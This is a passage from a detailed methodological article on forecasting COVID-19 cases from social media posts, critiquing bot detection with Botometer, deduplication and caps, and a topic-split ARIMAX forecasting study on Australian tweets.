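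Gallwitz and Kreil obtained the list of 197,971 flagged accounts from that vaccine study and took every 1,500th one to check by hand. Of the 132 accounts in this sample, 11 no longer existed. People ran 116 of the remaining 121, with no sign of automation. These people included paediatricians, a trauma surgeon and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two accounts were on the list because they had shared a post that sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever and mentioned the dog's vaccinations.

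The other five were partly or fully automated but harmless, such as a feed of research jobs. That is 4% of the sample, and the true figure, allowing for chance, is probably between 2% and 9%. Even if all 11 deleted accounts had been bots, the share would be only 12%.

Gallwitz and Kreil cite two COVID-19 studies in which almost none of the accounts that Botometer flagged as bots were automated. In the one on masks, Botometer flagged 29 of 500 accounts, but the researchers found no bots when they checked all 500 by hand. In the one on vaccines, it flagged 68 of 675, and only one was automated.

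### What can be said for Botometer

Some of these failures are the fault of the researchers who used Botometer. They chose the threshold of 0.5 themselves, and Botometer's developers introduced the more cautious CAP and now warn that scores for inactive accounts may be inaccurate. Gallwitz and Kreil also hand-checked only accounts that Botometer had flagged. Those checks are strong evidence of false alarms but can't show how many bots it missed among the other accounts. In a separate test on two lists of known bots, they had found that it missed 36% of one and 61% of the other, so they go too far when they conclude that the best estimate for bots among the German parties' followers is zero.

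Botometer can also rank accounts well even where its threshold works badly. Antenore and colleagues compared bots from a public directory with verified human users. Given a random account from each group, Botometer would score the bot higher 92% of the time. For a set of accounts that researchers had labelled by hand, using retweets from June 2018, the figure was only 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

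Elmas, who works at the observatory that runs Botometer, studied more than a million checks that members of the public made with the tool between 2020 and 2023. Accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day tended to have higher scores, and the platform had suspended 22% of them by August 2026, compared with an estimated 13% of all checked accounts. This is indirect evidence that the suspicions and the scores had some basis, but platforms also suspend people for spam and abuse.

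Scores can also change over time. *Machine Learning-based Automatic Annotation and Detection of COVID-19 Fake News* (2022) flagged 5,315 accounts in the summer of 2021. A year later, 1,941 of them scored as human. The study concludes that bots were most active during the pandemic's peak, but many of these accounts could have belonged to people all along. Botometer's scores are therefore somewhat informative about groups of accounts but a poor basis for deleting individual ones.

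### How a filter can remove patients

Suppose 1,000 accounts each publish one post about illness on a given day, and 50 of the accounts are bots. At the error rates Davoudi and colleagues measured for Botometer, a filter based on it would remove 27 bots and 77 people. Their improved classifier would remove 36 bots and 17 people.

Losing a steady 8% of patients' posts would not bias a forecast, but a loss that changes during an outbreak would. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gives almost the highest possible score to any new account with a single tweet, and that it often flags long-inactive accounts. A serious illness might prompt people who rarely post to write something, so the share of patients' posts lost could rise during an outbreak.

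In this invented example, a filter removes 5% of illness posts by regular users and 60% of those by people who rarely post.

| | Ordinary week | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Illness posts by regular users | 900 | 1,200 |
| Illness posts by rare users | 100 | 800 |
| All illness posts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Posts left after filtering | 895 | 1,460 |

If there is one case for every two illness posts, cases rise from 500 to 1,000. A model fitted to ordinary weeks would give each post that passes the filter a weight of 500/895, or 0.56, and forecast only 816 cases for the outbreak. Without the filter, it would forecast 1,000.

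The filter might still be worth using if it stopped a large flood of automated posts. But a detector that finds 54% of bots on average won't necessarily remove 54% of a flood. Accounts that one operator runs in the same way will have similar features, so the detector may catch nearly all of them or almost none.

### Fixes that need no detector

A forecaster can limit the damage without deciding which accounts are bots. One way is to count each account at most once a day. Aiello, Quercia and colleagues (2020), in *How Epidemic Psychology Works on Twitter*, did this with 122 million US tweets about COVID-19. For each day, they calculated the share of users who had used certain kinds of words, such as words for anxiety:

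$$f_c(t) = \frac{U_c(t)}{U(t)}$$

$U_c(t)$ is the number of users who posted at least one tweet with such a word on day $t$, and $U(t)$ is the number who posted anything about the virus. One account in their data had posted 15,823 tweets, but it could add at most one to any day's count. The researchers were studying emotions and did not test whether the method improves case forecasts.

Counting accounts instead of posts works well against a few very busy bots. In the tweets about Trump and the virus, counting each account once over the whole period would have reduced the bots' share from 56% to 18%. The method does much less when each bot posts only a little, and it would not reduce the count at all for 2,000 posts from 2,000 accounts. Most of the bots that Zhang and colleagues flagged posted a single tweet during the week, so counting each account once would have lowered their share only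 from 27% to 22%, excluding accounts without a score.

Removing duplicates is another option. Zong and colleagues removed retweets and exact copies, then removed nearly identical tweets from the same day, which they defined as those with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two tweets share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

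Two invented bot posts, "New case figures for Leeds today: 212" and "New case figures for Leeds today: 198", share six of their eight distinct words. Their similarity is 0.75, so the filter would keep only one. It would also keep only one of "I have the flu" and "I have the flu again", which share four of five words, for a similarity of 0.8, but could come from two different patients. Zong and colleagues were collecting examples of events, for which repeats are useless, but a forecaster needs to count both patients. The more people fall ill on the same day, the more of them will write nearly the same short sentence, so removing duplicates can make an outbreak look smaller. Removing only duplicates from the same account would partly solve this, but it would miss copies spread across many accounts.

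A forecaster can also cap sudden jumps, for example by limiting each day's count to twice the median of the previous seven days. If the median is 1,000 and a flood raises the count to 3,000, the cap cuts it to 2,000. At a weight of 0.5, this halves the error from 1,000 false cases to 500. A flood that builds slowly would never reach the cap.

The cap can also hide the start of a real epidemic. If illness posts double every three days, each day's count is about 2.5 times the median of the previous seven days, and the cap would remove about a fifth of the posts every day. When the count exceeds the cap, it may be better to have someone read a sample of the posts before deciding whether to remove any.

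### Language models and shared accounts

Forecasters can no longer use Botometer to check new posts. According to Elmas, people were still making about 520 checks a day in June 2023, but the number fell to zero by early July as Twitter restricted access to its data. The service returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which only provides past scores and so can't score recently created accounts.

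Language models have made bots harder to recognise. Older bots often repeated fixed phrases, but a language model can write 2,000 differently worded complaints about a fever. Removing duplicates would not catch these posts, and a classifier that looks for illness posts would probably accept them. Elmas notes that such bots cost almost nothing to run and can be profitable because X shares advertising revenue. An outbreak would be an obvious subject for anyone trying to attract attention, so these posts might well increase at the same time as real cases.

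*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from 2019 to 2024. Some detectors correctly classified more than 98% of accounts or posts in controlled tests, but in another study up to 29.6% of bots using language models escaped detection. These figures predate the models of 2025 and 2026, and they measure how well detectors performed in experiments, not the share of posts on any platform that a language model wrote.

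If only 5% of accounts were bots, a detector that correctly classified 98% of bots and 98% of people would still be wrong about more than a quarter of the accounts it flagged as bots.

Software agents that post through people's own accounts blur the distinction further. Partly automated accounts existed before these agents. Botometer's website let visitors label an account as a "cyborg", and 897 of the 5,710 responses that Elmas examined used that label. But an agent with access to someone's account can now write posts as well as schedule them.

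Suppose a woman with the flu asks her agent to tell her followers that she is ill. Software writes the post, but a forecaster should count it because there is a real patient. If the agent shares a news story about flu from the same account the next morning, the forecaster should leave that post out. A detector that gives the account a single score has to treat both posts alike, and it would probably classify the account as human because of its years of human activity. The forecaster would have to judge each post separately, which is difficult because a language model can invent a report of fever that reads exactly like a real one.

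## Splitting the count by latent topic

To train a classifier to find illness posts, people must first decide what to look for and label thousands of examples. Alternatively, an algorithm can sort all the posts into groups by vocabulary and count each group separately. The forecaster then keeps the counts that help predict cases, even if the groups have nothing to do with symptoms.

To see how this might help, suppose that 100 posts mention the virus on Monday, 60 about testing and 40 about cancelled football matches. On Tuesday the league postpones a final, and the football posts rise to 140. The total has doubled, so a forecast based on the total rises too. A model with separate counts can give each its own weight:

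$$\hat{y}_t = a + \sum_j \beta_j\, x_{j,t}$$

Here $x_{j,t}$ is the number of posts in group $j$ on day $t$. If testing posts have a weight of 5 and football posts a weight of 0, the forecast is 300 cases on both days.

If all the weights are equal, this model is the same as one that uses the total count, so separate counts can always fit past data at least as well as the total, even if the posts are split by their first letter. Only a test on later data can show whether the split was useful.

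### How LDA finds topics

A latent topic is a group of words that often occur together, which an algorithm finds without labelled examples. The usual algorithm is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). It ignores the order of the words in a post and assumes that the post came about like this:

1. Chance sets a mix of topics for the post, such as 90% topic A and 10% topic B. (The Dirichlet distribution in the method's name describes how likely each mix is.)
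2. For each word, chance picks one topic according to this mix.
3. Chance then picks a word from that topic, in which some words are more likely than others.

Nobody writes this way, but the assumption allows a program to work backwards from the words to the topics. In this invented example there are two topics and five words:

| Word | Probability in topic A | Probability in topic B |
|---|---|---|
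| fever | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| test | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| queue | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| shop | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| bread | 0.05 | 0.30 |

If $\theta$ is topic A's share of a post, the probability of each word is

$$p(w) = \theta\, p(w \mid A) + (1-\theta)\, p(w \mid B)$$

After the program removes common words from the post "Fever again, now in the queue for a test", the words "fever", "queue" and "test" remain. With $\theta = 0.9$, their probabilities are 0.275, 0.2 and 0.365, which multiply to 0.020. With $\theta = 0.1$, the product is 0.0013, so the post is much more likely to be mostly topic A. "Queue" doesn't help distinguish the topics because it is equally common in both, but the other words suggest that this queue is at a clinic rather than a bakery.

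In practice the program has to find the word probabilities as well. One common method starts by giving every word in every post a random topic. It then goes through the words many times, choosing a new topic for each and favouring topics that are already common in that post and often contain that word. Words that often appear in the same posts gradually end up in the same topic.

The result is a set of unnamed word lists, so a person has to look at "fever, test, queue" and decide that the list is about testing. Blei and colleagues called the lists topics because the word is intuitive, but claimed only that they were useful for describing how often words occur. The researcher must also choose the number of topics in advance.

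Short posts are difficult for LDA because they contain few words from which to infer topics. Xin, Yin and colleagues applied it to 25,027 replies to posts by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in *Identifying Public Response Topics to CDC COVID-19 Communications on Social Media* (2025). The topics had a coherence score of 0.31, where a higher score means that a topic's main words are more closely related. When a language model first rewrote the replies in formal English, the score rose to 0.50. The rewritten replies averaged 28 words, up from 27, so more uniform wording probably explains the improvement. Xin and colleagues did not test whether better topics lead to better forecasts.

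Researchers had adapted LDA to disease posts long before COVID-19. *Survey of Text-based Epidemic Intelligence* (2019) describes two such models. ATAM groups words for symptoms and treatments by ailment, and its authors used it to nowcast US flu counts, according to *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022). HFSTM goes through each user's tweets in order and estimates whether the user is healthy, exposed or infected. Both models start from posts that contain symptom keywords.

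### The Australian data

Lamsal and colleagues used LDA on posts about any aspect of the pandemic. They hoped that many small counts would make the forecast less vulnerable to bursts of automated posts than a single total would, but their experiment measured only the forecast's accuracy.

MegaGeoCOV is a collection of 21.3 million geotagged tweets from 245 countries and territories, posted between 1 January 2020 and 9 September 2021. The tweets came from a search of Twitter's archive for words such as "covid", "lockdown", "mask", "vaccine" and "flu". On average, 4.6 million tweets a day matched the search, and about 0.7% of them carried a geotag.

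Australia contributed 366,033 tweets. Lamsal and colleagues kept those with coordinates or a defined area and removed any with fewer than ten terms, which left 305,418, or about 493 a day. More than half came from Melbourne or Sydney.

Other researchers can download the collection only as a list of tweet identifiers, because Twitter did not allow its creators to share the text. Anyone who wants the text must retrieve it from the platform, where deleted and private tweets are no longer available, so the study probably cannot be repeated exactly. *MegaGeoCOV Extended*, an enlarged version by Lamsal, Read and Karunasekera, covers 25.2 million tweets and adds details such as the application that sent each tweet.

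### From posts to 54 daily series

Lamsal and colleagues first trained a language model to label each tweet as negative, neutral or positive. Its labels matched the human ones on 72% of the tweets set aside for checking, so roughly a quarter of the labels may be wrong.

They then ran LDA with every number of topics from 5 to 50. Coherence was highest with 18 and 22 topics, and they chose 18 because those topics were easier to interpret. The program used only nouns, so it kept "fever" and "hospital" but discarded "sick" and "coughing". A plain complaint about feeling ill could therefore have almost no words left.

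LDA gives each tweet a mix of topics, but Lamsal and colleagues counted each tweet only under its most likely topic. A tweet that was 35% about work, 33% about shopping and 32% about family would count entirely as work.

The researchers counted the tweets per day for each of the 54 combinations of eighteen topics and three sentiments, which gave 54 topic-sentiment series. An average series has about nine tweets a day. A count of nine typically varies by about three, or a third, through chance alone, while the daily total of 493 varies by less than 5%. Splitting the count can separate useful posts from useless ones, but it makes each count much noisier.

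### Choosing which series to use

The researchers tested whether each series Granger-causes daily cases, using lags of 1 to 14 days. They first removed trends by replacing both series with the changes in their daily changes. The forecasting model was to use only the series that passed at all 14 lags, and there were five:

| Sentiment | Typical words in the topic |
|---|---|
| Neutral | food, order, book, shop, market |
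| Neutral | mask, hospital, hand, patient, doctor |
| Neutral | work, job, business, worker, support |
| Positive | state, case, border, travel, restriction |
| Negative | quarantine, home, hotel, police, security |

None of these is mainly about being ill. The topic with "test", "symptom" and "fever" came close, because its neutral tweets passed at 12 lags. Tweets about shopping could still predict cases if people stock up when an outbreak begins, but they could also have passed by chance.

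With 54 series and 14 lags, there were 756 tests at the 5% level. If no series had any predictive value, about 38 tests would still be expected to succeed by chance. Requiring a series to pass at every lag gives some protection against false positives, but less than it seems. The test at lag 10 uses much of the same data as the test at lag 9, so a series that passes by chance at one lag will often pass at several. Lamsal and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests.

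They also give no end date for the data used in these tests. If the data ran to 9 September, the model's inputs were chosen partly using the case counts it had to predict. LDA certainly used tweets from those days, but this matters less because it did not use case counts.

### The forecasting model

The chosen series went into an ARIMAX model with settings (2, 2, 3). In simplified form:

$$\Delta^2 y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\theta_i\,\Delta^2 y_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{3}\phi_j\,\varepsilon_{t-j} + \sum_{s}\sum_{l=0}^{14}\beta_{s,l}\,x_{s,t-l} + \varepsilon_t$$

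$\Delta^2 y_t$ is the change in the daily change in cases. The first sum uses its two latest values and the second uses the three latest forecast errors. The third uses the number of posts in each series $s$ on the same day and on each of the previous 14 days.

For comparison, an ARIMA(6, 2, 7) model used only past cases. The researchers chose both models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters. They fitted the models to data up to 26 August 2021 and forecast the 14 days from 27 August to 9 September. Australia was in its third wave, and daily cases rose from 1,119 to 1,870 over those two weeks.

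Lamsal and colleagues also built models from the kinds of counts that earlier studies had used. These are their results at what they call the 5% level:

| Added to past cases | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 342.58 | 19.36% |
| All posts | 289.16 | 16.07% |
| Illness posts | 283.44 | 15.71% |
| Four Google search terms | 241.23 | 13.10% |
| Illness posts and search terms | 198.52 | 10.29% |
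| Topic-sentiment series | 175.31 | 9.24% |

The topic-sentiment series reduced the forecast error by 49% compared with using past cases alone, and by 39% compared with adding all posts. If these figures are right, splitting the count improves the forecast substantially.

### The published forecasts are probably upper limits

The published table has two figures per day for each model, one "at 5%" and one "at 1%", instead of a single forecast. Its caption calls them "upper values", and they behave like the upper limits of 95% and 99% prediction intervals.

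The documentation for statsmodels, a Python library that Lamsal and colleagues used for part of their analysis, shows how this could have happened. The library's ARIMA function returns a central forecast and an interval, and a setting of 0.05 produces a 95% interval. The setting does not affect the central forecast, so there would be no reason to report two versions of it.

The numbers also fit this explanation. For the model based on past cases, the gap between the two columns grows from 24 cases on the first day to 76 on the last, as expected if the columns are limits that widen with time. The first day's gap implies a typical error of about 39 cases, close to the 37.78 that the researchers report for the training data. For the topic model, the implied error is about 36 cases and the reported error is 32.97.

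If the intervals are normal, the central forecasts are easy to recover. The upper limit of a 95% interval lies 1.96 standard deviations above the centre, and that of a 99% interval lies 2.58 above it. With $U_{95}$ and $U_{99}$ for the two limits, the centre is

$$U_{95} - 3.18\,(U_{99} - U_{95})$$

because 1.96 is 3.18 times the difference between 2.58 and 1.96 (before rounding). On 9 September, the topic model's limits were 1,661 and 1,731. The difference is 70, so the central forecast was about 1,661 − 223 = 1,438 cases. The same calculation for other days gives:

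| Day | Actual cases | Past cases: published | Past cases: centre | Topic series: published | Topic series: centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August | 1,119 | 1,068 | 992 | 1,116 | 1,046 |
| 31 August | 1,225 | 1,161 | 1,053 | 1,242 | 1,147 |
| 3 September | 1,741 | 1,230 | 1,071 | 1,413 | 1,267 |
| 6 September | 1,466 | 1,279 | 1,079 | 1,529 | 1,348 |
| 9 September | 1,870 | 1,334 | 1,092 | 1,661 | 1,438 |

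Over all 14 days, the central forecasts have an RMSE of about 497 cases for the model based on past cases and 303 for the topic model. Lamsal and colleagues did not publish these figures, which depend on the assumption of normal intervals. If they are right, the topic series still reduced the error by about 39%, so the main result holds. But both models' forecasts were far too low. The model based on past cases predicted only a slight rise, and the topic model predicted about half of the actual rise.

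Scoring a model on its upper limits makes it look better when its forecasts are too low. This also explains why the results at the 1% level seem more accurate, with an RMSE of 143.76 for the topic model. A 99% interval is wider, so its upper limit is higher and, in this case, closer to the real figures. Using the upper limits of a 99.9% interval would have reduced the RMSE further, to about 120, without improving the forecast.

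The 95% intervals were much too narrow. Actual cases exceeded the upper limit on all 14 days for the model based on past cases, and on 12 of the 14 for the topic model. A hospital that prepared for the upper limit would have been short of beds almost every day.

The reported values of the paper's third measure, $R^2$, hide the problem. Lamsal and colleagues define $R^2$ by comparing a model's squared errors with those of a flat line at the average number of cases. Under this definition, even the published upper values give −1.45 for past cases and 0.36 for the topic model. The paper instead reports 0.67 and 0.75, the squared correlations between forecasts and cases, which can be high even if the forecast is hundreds of cases too low every day.

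For the other models, Lamsal and colleagues published only the overall errors at the two levels. If the intervals were about as wide as those of the two models above, these errors imply that the central forecasts had an RMSE of roughly 440 with all posts, 430 with illness posts, 380 with search terms, and 340 with illness posts and search terms together. The topic model's 303 is still the lowest, about 30% below the result for all posts.

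### What a forecaster could have known on 26 August

To predict cases on 9 September, the topic model needs the number of posts on that day and each of the previous 14. On 26 August, 14 of these 15 counts were still in the future. Over the whole test, half of the post counts the model needs come from the test days.

The user has to supply these counts for every day of the forecast, because the statsmodels function does not predict them. Lamsal and colleagues had already collected the tweets up to 9 September and describe no method for predicting post counts, so they probably supplied the actual counts. A textbook chapter, *Forecasting with regression*, calls a forecast that uses later information "ex post", and one that uses only what is known at the time "ex ante".

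If so, the comparison was unfair to the model based on past cases. The topic model used posts from September, while the other model used no data after 26 August. A forecaster who had the posts from 8 September would also have had most of the case counts up to that date. Those counts would have corrected much of the error, since both models went wrong mainly by missing a rise that was obvious by 3 September. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much posts improve a forecast for the next day or week when both models have the latest cases.

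### Were the rival counts treated fairly?

It is not entirely clear how many series the topic model used. Five met the stated rule, but a table comparing the models lists 14. That is also the number that passed at ten or more lags, so Lamsal and colleagues may have used a looser rule than the one they describe. With 15 counts for each series (the same day and 14 lags), 14 series would mean 210 inputs for about 590 days of data, and a model with so many weights can easily fit coincidences.

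The AIC suggests that there were five series rather than fourteen. Since the AIC adds 2 for each parameter, the reported score of 5,941 and training error of 32.97 imply about 81 parameters. Five series account for 75 of these, and the rest of the model for about six. Fourteen series would bring the total to 216 parameters and the score to around 6,200.

The topic model adds five series with 15 counts each. The fairest comparison is with the model that uses illness posts and search terms, because it adds the same number. The topic model's published error is 12% lower than that model's, and 39% lower than that of the model with all posts, which adds a single series. Some of the larger reduction may come from having more series. Lamsal and colleagues could have checked this by dividing the same tweets at random into 54 groups and applying the same selection.

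The Australian comparison also identified illness posts less precisely than Shen and colleagues, who had trained a classifier on thousands of hand-labelled posts. It used every tweet that LDA assigned to a single topic, whose main words include "test", "clinic", "symptom" and "fever", but also "today", "tomorrow", "queue" and "tracer". A complaint about a long queue at a testing centre would count as an illness post. The result therefore shows that five topic-sentiment series beat one topic, which is much less surprising than beating a count of people who reported being ill.

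The most serious limitation is that there was only one test. All 14 forecasts started from the same day, so a model that began with too flat a curve would be wrong on all of them, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than to 14. Lamsal and colleagues chose a steep part of the wave because they thought posts would be most useful there. That choice is sensible, but it doesn't show how the model would have done when cases were falling, or how often it would have predicted a rise that never came.

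When they first compared types of model using past cases alone, they repeated the test over several periods. ARIMA had an average RMSE of 135, compared with 236 for Prophet, a forecasting program from Facebook, and 342 for XGBoost, a machine-learning method. Comparing forecasts with and without posts over several periods would also have been far more convincing than comparing them over a single fortnight.

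### A forecast for the following week

Lamsal and colleagues also forecast the week from 10 to 16 September with a vector autoregressive (VAR) model. This predicts several series at once, each from the past of all of them:

$$\mathbf{z}_t = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{j=1}^{15} \Theta_j\, \mathbf{z}_{t-j} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t$ lists the day's cases and its count in each topic-sentiment series, $\mathbf{c}$ is a list of constants, and each $\Theta_j$ is a table of weights for the values $j$ days earlier. Because the model forecasts the posts as well as the cases, it needs no future data. LDA had not used tweets from that week either, so this is a cleaner test than the first one.

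The forecasts had a MAPE of 9.08% and an RMSE of 224.65. Without 10 September, when cases rose suddenly, these fall to 6.74% and 142.8. The difference implies that the model missed by about 480 cases that day. The researchers present the rise as an exception, but a health department would want posts to warn it of sudden rises in particular.

The VAR model's 9% error over a week is hard to judge because the paper gives no forecast for the same week based on past cases alone. The model may have done well because cases were no longer climbing so steeply, in which case a much simpler model would have done well too.

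### Tests in other places

No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the Australian study on another country or wave, but some studies have tested parts of the idea.

*Leveraging Prompt-Based Large Language Models* (2024) examined five themes in Reddit communities that opposed COVID-19 health measures. The number of posts about masks Granger-caused new US cases at a lag of five days, whereas cases came nine days before posts about the pandemic's effects on society and the economy. A total count would mix posts that precede cases with posts that follow them, which is a good reason to count them separately.

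The researchers suggest that hostile posts about masks may have led people to stop wearing them, and that infections then rose. A five-day lag is too short for this, because most infections take longer to enter the official count. The posts and the cases more likely had a common cause, such as news of a growing outbreak, or matched by chance, since the researchers tried lags from 1 to 14 days.

Even a real relationship may not hold everywhere. *A Novel Approach for the Early Detection of Medical Resource Demand Surges* tested whether the number of negative COVID-19 tweets Granger-causes demand for intensive-care beds in Brazil. The test was positive in 6 of the country's 27 states and districts, while chance alone would produce one or two positive results.

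*Forecasting COVID-19 Caseloads Using Unsupervised Embedding Clusters of Social Media Posts* (Drinkall, Zohren and Pierrehumbert, 2022) is the closest independent test of forecasts. It used comments from the Reddit COVID-19 forums for Washington, California, Texas and Florida. Instead of LDA, it used a language model that turns each comment into a list of numbers, with similar lists for comments of similar meaning. A second algorithm looked for dense groups of comments and discarded any comments outside them. This is a sensible change from the Australian method, which forced every tweet into one of 18 topics.

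For each state, Drinkall and colleagues kept the 25 groups whose daily counts were most closely related to cases. They trained their forecasting models on data up to the end of 2020 and tested them on January and February 2021. They scaled the data to run from 0 to 1, so the errors are not numbers of cases:

| Forecast | Average RMSE |
|---|---|
| Repeat the latest figure | 0.0366 |
| Neural network with past cases | 0.0291 |
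| The same network with past cases and Reddit groups | 0.0284 |

Most of the forecasts' accuracy came from past cases. Adding the groups reduced the error by only 2.4%, though the difference was statistically significant. The reduction was largest for forecasts two weeks ahead, at about 4.5%.

The gain may have been so much smaller than in Australia for several reasons. The neural network may have made better use of past cases than Lamsal and colleagues' ARIMA model did, leaving less for posts to add. The test also covered four states and two months, so a fortnight when the forecasts happened to do well would have had less effect on the average. And if the Australian model used real posts from the test days, its gain would be larger than any true forecast could achieve.

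Drinkall and colleagues got much better results on the easier question of whether cases would rise by more than a given percentage. Predictions from Reddit groups alone were correct 80% of the time, compared with 63% for predictions from counts of words on a fixed list of COVID-19 terms. This supports sorting posts by meaning instead of relying on keywords. But the researchers picked the test days at random and used seven-day averages, so a test day often shared six of its seven days of data with a training day. The method would probably be less than 80% accurate on a new wave.

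An algorithm can choose useful groups, but it can also choose misleading ones. In that experiment, a group about illness, with words such as "cough" and "fever", was among the five most important in all four states. In Texas, however, it ranked below a group about voter fraud, whose main words were "vote", "mail", "voter" and "fraud". These comments probably seemed to predict the autumn rise in cases because the presidential election of November 2020 fell in the middle of it, so they would not help in a wave without an election.

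## Whether topic splitting withstands automated floods

Lamsal and colleagues hoped splitting the count by topic would make forecasts less vulnerable to floods. Suppose software sends 2,000 posts about a politician's speech. If the series of political posts never helped to predict cases, the forecaster has already dropped it, so the flood does not affect the forecast.

The Australian results give this argument some support. One of the 18 topics consists mainly of political words such as "government", "morrison" and "labor". None of its three series was among the 14 that passed the Granger test at ten or more lags, so posts sorted into that topic could not have affected the forecast.

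### How large the error is

Suppose software adds $F$ posts, and a share $q_j$ of them falls in series $j$. If each post in that series is worth $\beta_j$ cases, the split model's error is

$$F\sum_j \beta_j q_j$$

If the model uses a single total, the error is $\beta F$. Splitting therefore helps only if the series that receive the flood have a smaller average weight than $\beta$, counting dropped series as having zero weight. In a model with several lags, $\beta_j$ is the sum of a series' weights, and the error is spread over as many days as there are lags.

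Small series tend to need large weights. Imagine an ordinary day with 500 cases and 500 posts, spread evenly over 50 series. A model that uses the total needs a weight of 1. A model that keeps five of the series has only 50 posts from which to predict the same 500 cases, so each post needs a weight of 10. A flood of 200 posts then has these effects:

| Where the 200 posts fall | False cases, total count | False cases, five series |
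|---|---|---|
| Only in dropped series | 200 | 0 |
| Evenly over all 50 series | 200 | 200 |
| Half in one kept series, half in dropped ones | 200 | 1,000 |
| All in one kept series | 200 | 2,000 |

The two models do equally badly when the flood has the same mix of themes as ordinary posts, provided both models respond equally to a general rise in posting. If $p_j$ is the usual share of posts in series $j$, the first condition is $q_j = p_j$ and the second is $\beta = \sum_j \beta_j p_j$.

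Splitting doesn't reduce the average error from floods on random themes either. If each flood falls entirely within one of the 50 series, and each series is equally likely, the flood adds no cases to the forecast nine times out of ten and 2,000 cases the tenth time. The average error is still 200 cases, but the root mean squared error rises from 200 to 632.

A model that includes past cases would give posts smaller weights, so the numbers in both columns would be smaller. Some weights could also be negative. If a kept series had a weight of −5, adding 60 automated posts to it would cut the forecast from 500 cases to 200, which could hide an outbreak.

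### A few dozen posts are enough

An average Australian series has nine posts a day. Adding 27 automated posts in a day would quadruple that number but raise the daily total by only 5%. Nobody would notice a rise that small, because the total ranged from 7 to 2,297 over the period.

Someone watching the individual series might notice the flood, because a jump of 27 is about nine times the usual chance variation in such a small count. Splitting could therefore help detect a flood even where it doesn't protect the forecast. But real events, such as an outbreak in a quarantine hotel, can also multiply the posts on a topic, so a person would have to read some of them before deciding what to do.

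The Australian model adds up the contributions of the series, so one flooded series can move the forecast without limit. Making a separate forecast from each series and taking the median would give better protection. If five forecasts are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and a flood raises the third to 2,500, the mean rises from 500 to 900 but the median rises only to 510. This method fails if the flood reaches three of the five series, and it may be less accurate on ordinary days.

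### What happened to copies in the Australian data

Lamsal and colleagues removed duplicate tweets only from the data they used to train LDA. They then used the trained model to sort all 305,418 tweets, including the duplicates, by topic, and made the daily counts from this full set. They did not filter out bots or simulate an automated flood.

There were only 533 exact copies in 20 months, so this probably made little difference to the results, but it could matter a great deal in a flood. If software posted the same bulletin 2,000 times, LDA would learn from one copy, but all 2,000 would enter the counts. Because the copies are identical, they should get the same topic and sentiment, so they would all be counted in the same series.

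There may also have been more repetition than the 533 copies suggest. The researchers removed duplicates before deleting links and user names, so two posts with the same words but different links counted as different texts.

They could not check for overactive accounts at this stage, because they had kept only each tweet's time, text and place. *Is Working From Home The New Norm?* (2020) did make such a check, and removed 317,101 COVID-19 tweets from 32 accounts that had each posted more than 5,000. It removed another 120,932 from 36 accounts that had each posted more than 1,000 tweets at suspiciously regular intervals.

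### Do location tags keep bots out?

Every tweet in the Australian data had a location attached, but this may not have excluded most bots. Studies of geotagged tweets have found many automated posts.

Tsou (2017), in *Identifying Data Noises, User Biases, and System Errors in Geo-tagged Twitter Messages*, classified 29% of geotagged tweets in San Diego and 53% in Columbus, Ohio, as noise. *Estimating hourly population distribution change at high spatiotemporal resolution in urban areas* (2018) removed 13% of geotagged tweets in San Diego, using a list of known posting applications and general rules for spotting bots. Job adverts alone made up 9% of the geotagged tweets. In the data for *Scaling laws in geo-located Twitter data* (2017), six automated accounts, linked to things such as weather stations and solar panels, produced 901,121 geotagged tweets, 36% of the total.

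These accounts have good reason to attach a location, since a job or a weather reading belongs to a particular place. Other bots invent their locations. *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of 'Star Wars' botnet in Twitter* (2017) describes a map on which tweets formed two sharp-edged rectangles over North America and Europe, and seemed to come from open sea, deserts and frozen land. Software had probably picked the coordinates at random to make the accounts look local.

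*Twitter Activity Timeline as a Signature of Urban Neighborhood* (2017) also found that many automated applications in New York published geotagged posts in heavy, short bursts. The study removed them because they could distort a time series.

None of these studies looked only at posts about a disease. A weather station's automated posts would rarely match a search for "covid" or "mask", so the share of bots in the Australian data could be much lower. Requiring a location also excludes any flood of posts without one. But *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023) found that 0.5% of all tweets on one day had a geotag. If 10,000 automated posts from Australia were geotagged at that rate, 50 would remain, enough to swamp a series of nine.

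Requiring geotags also changes which human posts remain. *Geolocated social media posts are happier* compared 1.3 million geotagged tweets with as many random ones. The geotagged tweets were more positive and often concerned special events such as weddings and graduations. People who are ill in bed may be less likely to share their location, so the requirement could remove many of the posts a forecaster most wants.

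### What bots write about

Splitting by topic can isolate automated posts only if bots and people write about different things. *Assessing the Role of Social Bots During the COVID-19 Pandemic* compared their English-language tweets from March to June 2020 using LDA, also with 18 topics. It divided the accounts that Botometer flagged into self-declared bots and other bots. These two groups made up 8.4% of the accounts compared and wrote 21% of the 10.1 million tweets.

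The most active self-declared bots posted official figures for cases and deaths, and others posted news. Bots that did not declare themselves mostly criticised politicians and pandemic measures, while people tended to share their experiences and give advice.

However, the topics overlapped heavily. A topic about case reports from Africa and the Indian state of Maharashtra showed one of the clearest differences, containing 18.2% of self-declared bots, 10.4% of other bots and 10.7% of people. People far outnumber bots, so they still made up 89% of the accounts in that topic. Dropping it would remove fewer than a fifth of the self-declared bots and lose more than a tenth of the people.

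The groups differed even less in mood. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average was 0.011 for people, 0.008 for self-declared bots and −0.016 for other bots, while scores within each group typically varied by about 0.4. Some of the "bots" were probably people whom Botometer had misclassified, which may have made the groups look more alike than they were.

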